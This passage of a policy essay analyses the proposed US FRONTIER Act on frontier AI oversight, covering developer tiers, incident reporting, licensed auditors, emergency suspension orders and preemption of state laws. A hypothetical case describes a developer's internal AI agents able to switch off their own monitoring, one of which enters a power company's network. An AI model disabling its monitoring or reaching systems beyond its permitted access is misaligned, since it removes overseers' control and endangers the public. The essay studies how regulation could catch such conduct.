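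Random assignment would also work differently with only a handful of qualified auditors, because each would soon have worked with every developer and might hope for a job or a contract from one of them. Assigning a new auditor every year would waste time, since each would have to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for industries where this learning is expensive, and frontier AI is probably one of them.

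Khan questions whether private auditors are necessary. Governments usually rely on them when there are too many companies to examine directly, but she counts only about five frontier developers. A government team could examine all of them without depending on their fees, but it would not necessarily be independent. FAA managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favor even though Boeing did not pay the managers' salaries, so someone outside the testing agency would need to re-check the government's tests too.

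## The FRONTIER Act and its licensed auditors

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would create a federal license for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess how well the largest AI companies control catastrophic risks. AI developers would not need a license, but they would have to report serious incidents, and the bigger ones would also have to register and hire auditors. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a dangerous model, including one that a company uses only internally.

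Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, with three sponsors from each party.

### Which developers it covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, developers in each higher tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below it.

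| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, and get a yearly audit of whether it follows the framework |
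| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period | Hire a licensed IVO to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

A developer must meet both financial thresholds to move up a tier, so the bill could miss a company that spends heavily and sells little. Suppose a company raises $12 billion, spends it all on frontier models and uses them only for its own research. Because it has no revenue, it stays in the lowest tier. It would have to report serious incidents, but it would not have to register or have a safety framework or an auditor. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a threshold based on spending alone, which would cover this company.

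A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would run the system and could raise the thresholds. Only Congress could lower them, as under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

### Registration and incident reports

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every year. The statement lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, and contains nothing about its models. The bill gives the Under Secretary no power to turn away a company that files the statement and pays the fee, so the requirement is less like a license than its wording suggests.

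The fine for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day. If Alder, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, earns $20 million a day from a model, a year of fines would cost it less than four and a half hours' revenue. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, and an order to stop operating would worry Alder much more than the fine.

Most of the reporting duties resemble those in the state laws, but the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Bullock (2026) explains the need for these minimums in *Congress Should Do Something*, his commentary on an earlier draft of the bill. He says xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices in cursory terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more. Large developers would also have to summarize the risks from internal use every three months,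 unless the Under Secretary agreed to a different schedule.

A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. That period would start when it learns facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened, so it could not wait until it had finished investigating. OpenAI spent at least 29 days checking the facts before it told Services Australia about the Medicare break-in, so it would probably have missed this deadline if the break-in counted as a loss of control. Unlike California's law, the bill covers stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody gets hurt.

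The Act's rule against false statements is narrower than California's. It covers knowingly false statements in the report a developer publishes with a new model, while California bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. A separate provision covers what the largest developers report about their IVO assessments. A false incident report would have to be handled under the general federal law against lying to the government.

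The FRONTIER Act sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation for breaking most of these rules, and each day counts as a separate violation. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill uses the same figure as a minimum, so a judge could impose far less under the FRONTIER Act for a violation of the same length.

### What a licensed auditor can do

To get a license, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff qualifications. The Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate. Once licensed, the IVO could ask a very large developer for unredacted records, system access and staff interviews. It would assess internal models as well as released ones.

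The IVO must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot hold back a final report it dislikes. If the IVO decides that an earlier favorable finding is no longer valid, it has seven days to send a supplemental report. This helps with the problem Kwon and Casper identified, in which a company keeps changing a system after assessing it.

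An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. For less urgent problems, it recommends corrective action. The developer must describe what it has done or plans to do, and the IVO then gives an opinion on whether that is enough.

The bill does not clearly require the developer to fix the problems an IVO finds. It sets fines for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or misrepresenting the response to a report, but not for rejecting the IVO's advice. Bullock criticized the earlier draft for the same gap. The Under Secretary is supposed to write rules about when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules might close the gap, but Bullock warns that courts have become skeptical of agencies that read their powers broadly. Congress could settle the matter by adding a fine for failing to make a required correction.

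An IVO's standard for approval is also permissive. Under it, a developer's safety measures are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, for an expected loss of $10 billion. If the IVO accepted an estimate of $20 billion in benefits, it could find the risk acceptable. The developer would probably supply that estimate, and the bill does not specify whether the developer's own profits count as benefits.

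### Immunity from lawsuits

People harmed by a catastrophe could sue the IVO that had assessed the model only for death or serious physical injury that resulted from the IVO's willful misconduct, and they would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A business that lost $1 billion in property could not sue, even if the IVO had deliberately lied. An IVO that followed the rules would not be guilty of willful misconduct, whatever harm resulted.

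Auditors have a reasonable case for some protection from lawsuits. An audit firm could not survive a judgment for a billion-dollar disaster, and few firms would enter the market if one mistake could bankrupt them. But the threat of lawsuits would give auditors a reason to be careful. The bill bans deliberate misrepresentation by IVOs but sets no fine for it, so their main risks would be losing their licenses or being prosecuted for false statements. Congress could keep the incentive and limit the cost by making a negligent IVO liable up to a fixed amount.

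### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model if the Secretary finds that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. As in California's law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

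The bill does not make clear how soon a disaster must be expected for the risk to count as imminent. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk must exist now or soon, but the disaster itself might be years away. Read literally, the definition could cover a released model that gives a little help to someone who will need three years to build a weapon. A developer would argue that "imminent" must mean more than that. Congress should settle this before a Secretary has to decide in an emergency.

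The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary can then make the full written finding and issue a final order for 90 days. The final order can be renewed any number of times, each time with a new finding based on current facts.

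An order can restrict particular users or uses, or apply only while certain safeguards are missing. Commerce lacked such a narrow remedy in June, though Amazon's technique probably did not pose a big enough risk to justify an order. An order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by fine-tuning and renaming the model. The order would also bind a cloud company that knew about it and kept helping to run the model.

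Violations carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violates an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. The fine alone would not be enough to make Alder comply, because the maximum is half the model's daily revenue. The threat of prison and a court injunction probably would be enough.

A developer could ask for a hearing on a provisional order within 10 days. The Commerce Department would hold the hearing, and the Secretary would have to show the evidence and prove that it supports the order. The courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except to hear constitutional claims. Alder could therefore lose $900 million in revenue over 45 days before a judge considered whether the Secretary had the facts right. A federal court in Washington could then overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay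 in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But the government could still use export controls if it gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign military.

### From a deficiency to an order

Suppose Alder hires an IVO called Cedar, which has already given Alder one favorable report. Cedar now wants to know whether Alder's internal AI agents can switch off the system that monitors them.

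| Date | What happens | How Alder can delay or narrow the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Cedar asks for the agents' logs | Argue that Cedar does not need all of them |
| March 23 | Alder provides logs from four of its ten research teams | Say the other logs are irrelevant, or let Cedar read them only on site |
| April 6 | Cedar determines that agents can switch off the monitoring | Dispute a draft of the finding so that Cedar takes longer to reach it |
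| April 13 | Cedar sends a supplemental report to Alder and the Under Secretary | No formal way to stop it |
| April 20 | Alder describes its planned fix | Promise a fix without a completion date |
| April 27 | Cedar gives Alder its opinion of the fix | Press Cedar to accept a partial fix |
| May 4 | Alder sends its response and Cedar's opinion to the Under Secretary | Wait until this date, which is the deadline |
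| May 11 | Cedar learns that an unmonitored agent has entered a power company's network, and determines that the risk is imminent | Argue that the agent could not have caused a disaster |
| May 14 | Cedar refers the case to the Secretary | No formal way to stop it |
| May 18 | The Secretary suspends internal use of the model | Ask for a hearing |

The order comes 77 days after Cedar's first request and 42 days after it confirmed the flaw. Most of Alder's chances to delay come before April 6, because the bill requires "timely" access but sets no deadline. Alder may also impose reasonable security rules to protect trade secrets. If a court found the logs three weeks late, the maximum fine for that violation would be $21 million, about one day's revenue from the model. Cedar must describe any serious limit on its access in its report, but the report would come after the delay.

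Alder might also prevent Cedar from requesting the logs at all. Cedar can ask for them only if it knows that the agents exist and that Alder logs what they do. It might learn this from Alder's engineers, whom it has a right to interview. But none of the bill's nine sections protects whistleblowers, so an engineer who volunteered the information would have to rely on other laws for protection.

The Secretary has no deadline for acting on a referral and may do nothing. If the Secretary issues a provisional order on May 18, it expires by July 2. Alder can shorten that period by asking for a hearing quickly. If Alder asks on May 19, the Secretary must decide by June 18, and the provisional order ends by June 25 unless a final order has replaced it. A final order issued on June 25 would last until September 23.

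The Under Secretary could have intervened earlier by ordering a new assessment after the April 13 report, either to check the finding or to find out whether Alder was really fixing the flaw. This would have been the best chance to act before the agent reached the power company, but it would have depended on somebody at Commerce reading the report promptly and understanding it.

### When the developer hires its own auditor

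Alder chooses Cedar and presumably pays it. The Gujarat experiment is a good reason to distrust that arrangement. Bullock expects a race to the bottom under Illinois's law, with auditors competing to cause their customers the least trouble. He thinks federal licensing and detailed rules could prevent this.

The bill has one strong safeguard, which gives an IVO a reason to report any flaw it suspects. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable risk controls, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

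Whether this outweighs the wish to keep a client depends on the numbers. Let v be the value to Cedar of Alder's future business, and V the value of all its business. Let h be the chance that Alder replaces Cedar after a harsh report, and q the chance that Cedar loses its license after a lenient one. If Cedar cares only about money, it will report honestly when

qV > hv.

Suppose Alder's business is worth $20 million to Cedar, all of Cedar's business is worth $60 million, and a harsh report has a 50 percent chance of losing Cedar the Alder contract. Honesty then costs Cedar $10 million on average, so it pays only if being lenient carries a greater than about 17 percent chance of losing Cedar its license. If Alder is Cedar's only client, that chance has to be above 50 percent. An auditor with several clients is therefore harder for any one of them to influence, but auditors may have few clients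 because only a few companies are likely to count as very large developers.

The Under Secretary can raise q by re-checking reports. The bill allows extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, and its wording seems to let the Under Secretary choose a different IVO to do them. But revoking an IVO's license would be awkward if there were only two or three IVOs, because developers might be left with nobody qualified to assess them. An IVO that expected the government to hesitate for this reason would be less worried about losing its license.

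The bill has more explicit safeguards for the less demanding of its two audits. When a large developer hires an auditor to check whether it follows its own framework, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The section on IVOs leaves these matters to rules the Under Secretary would write. The bill doesn't stop Alder from replacing Cedar after a harsh report. Congress could fix this by requiring the Under Secretary's consent before a developer dismisses its IVO, or by having the government assign IVOs at random.

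Supporters see advantages in a private market. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law. IVOs could update their tests as models change, and would lose their licenses if their methods became obsolete. Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, welcomed the prospect of a competitive market. Competition could produce better tests, but it could also reward leniency, as in Gujarat.

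### Whether the Commerce Department could run it

The FRONTIER Act grew from a June draft that would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year to oversee the auditors. The Act instead gives the job to the new Under Secretary, sets no budget, and allows fees only to cover the cost of registration. The essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the office's duties, which include reviewing incident reports, licensing IVOs and advising the Secretary on emergency orders. The office would have to write the required regulations within 180 days.

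The audits would start much later than that. A very large developer has a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on the work, and the first report could come six months after that. Even if the Under Secretary licensed an IVO on the 180th day, the first report might not arrive until almost two years after the bill became law. If the Under Secretary never licensed one, the requirement would never take effect. Bullock noted that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns, so this is a real possibility. A simple remedy would be to have government staff carry out the assessments if no IVO has a license by a fixed date.

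### The June draft and the rival proposals

Obernolte and Trahan released the 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4. It covered education, jobs and research as well as safety. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* pointed out that it relied on private audits and gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release. The sponsors later put its safety provisions into July's FRONTIER Act and strengthened several of them. The draft gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, rather than the Act's 72 hours, and its auditing and transparency rules would have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). But the draft would have required IVO audits every six months for any frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million, while the Act limits IVO assessments to the very largest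 companies.

The main proposals differ most in who could stop a model.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | No federal agency | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July | The Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | The Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies, including loss of control |
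| Senate negotiations, September | The federal government, subject to challenge in court | The model is unsafe |
| Anthropic's draft, October | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage |

Anthropic's draft would also have developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. CNA reports that the evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when the IVO identifies the risk. If an evaluator found an imminent risk in the second week of a ten-week assessment, the 72 hours under Anthropic's draft would apparently not start until eight weeks later.

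Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from a Secretary who acts on weak evidence or for political reasons. It need not be slow, since courts can issue emergency orders within days or even hours. But the government would have to persuade a judge to suspend a model that the developer understands much better than anyone else. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary suspend a model first and defend the decision later, which is safer if the danger is real but costs the company more if it isn't. A good compromise would let the Secretary suspend a model for about a week and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

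Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. An Anthropic spokesperson said the proposal would let the government block dangerous deployments and require developers to test their most powerful models.

The AI Kill Switch Act would ensure that developers can obey an order to shut down a model. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), a company without a way to shut down its model could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order up to $20 million. A federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents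 the law covers. An inspector could check compliance directly, as with the shutdown duty in California's vetoed bill. The requirement would complement the FRONTIER Act, which lets the Secretary suspend a model but doesn't require developers to build a reliable way to turn it off.

The duty of care being discussed in the Senate would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, led the talks. Stan reports that they disagreed over who should run the safety tests, and that Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. A duty of care would cover risks that are not on any test list, but a court would usually need the developer's internal records to decide whether its precautions had been reasonable. When the talks stalled in late September,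 Cruz told Everett and Gold that he was "frustrated" that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI, the news agency ANI reported. An evaluator working inside the company every day could notice changes that someone preparing a report every six months would miss. But these pledges give the evaluator no legal right to records and no duty to warn the government. The FRONTIER Act could supply both, since it requires "ongoing" assessment and an IVO could permanently place staff at the developer's offices.

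### The dispute over state laws

Preemption, meaning federal law overriding state law, has drawn more opposition than any other part of the bill. Obernolte and Trahan wanted one national standard. The June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO objected to the draft, while two technology trade groups supported it. Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic AI commission said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue.

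Groups in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts, including Common Cause and the Disability Law Center, also asked her to reconsider, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The Senate had already rejected one attempt to block state AI laws, voting 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill, the Future of Privacy Forum notes.

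Bullock thought the June draft had the best federal safety provisions yet proposed but would do more harm than good because it overrode too many state laws. He would have accepted a "one-to-one" exchange, in which federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports replaced only the state rules on the same subjects. The July bill comes close to that. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay that welcomed the revision, points out that preemption now covers three specific functions instead of model development in general.

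The July version is narrower but has no expiration date. Its effect on existing state laws is also unclear. States could not enforce any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas. California's SB 53 would remain enforceable if "new" means created after the bill passes, but much of it could become unenforceable if "new" means beyond the federal obligations. According to Saxena, Trahan's office has said that the bill would federalize the California, New York and Illinois safety laws, which suggests that the sponsors expect the federal rules to replace them.

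If they do, there could be a period with almost no rules. The bill doesn't delay preemption, but it would give developers a year to publish their federal safety frameworks and the Under Secretary 180 days to set up incident reporting. Illinois's yearly audits could disappear long before the first IVO reported. Congress could avoid this by letting each state rule continue until its federal replacement is working.

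States could still enforce general laws, such as the Unfair Competition Law that California is using against OpenAI. A state attorney general who opted in would receive incident reports and IVO reports, and could sue for the federal penalty of up to $1 million a day, potentially much more than SB 53 allows. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop while the federal one continued. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore delay a strong state case by bringing a weak federal one.

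After the November election, Trahan began revising the bill. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico. The federal 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would replace California's 15-day deadline, but a state could still require reports within 24 hours or assign auditors at random. This would let states fix some of the bill's weaknesses without waiting for Congress, but companies would lose the single national standard that made the bill attractive to many of them.

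Trahan also wants to expand incident reporting and to require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Much of this work happens inside companies before any release, so the government would learn more about the models it knows least about. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto the bill. Trahan will therefore still need Republican support, which weaker preemption will make harder to get.
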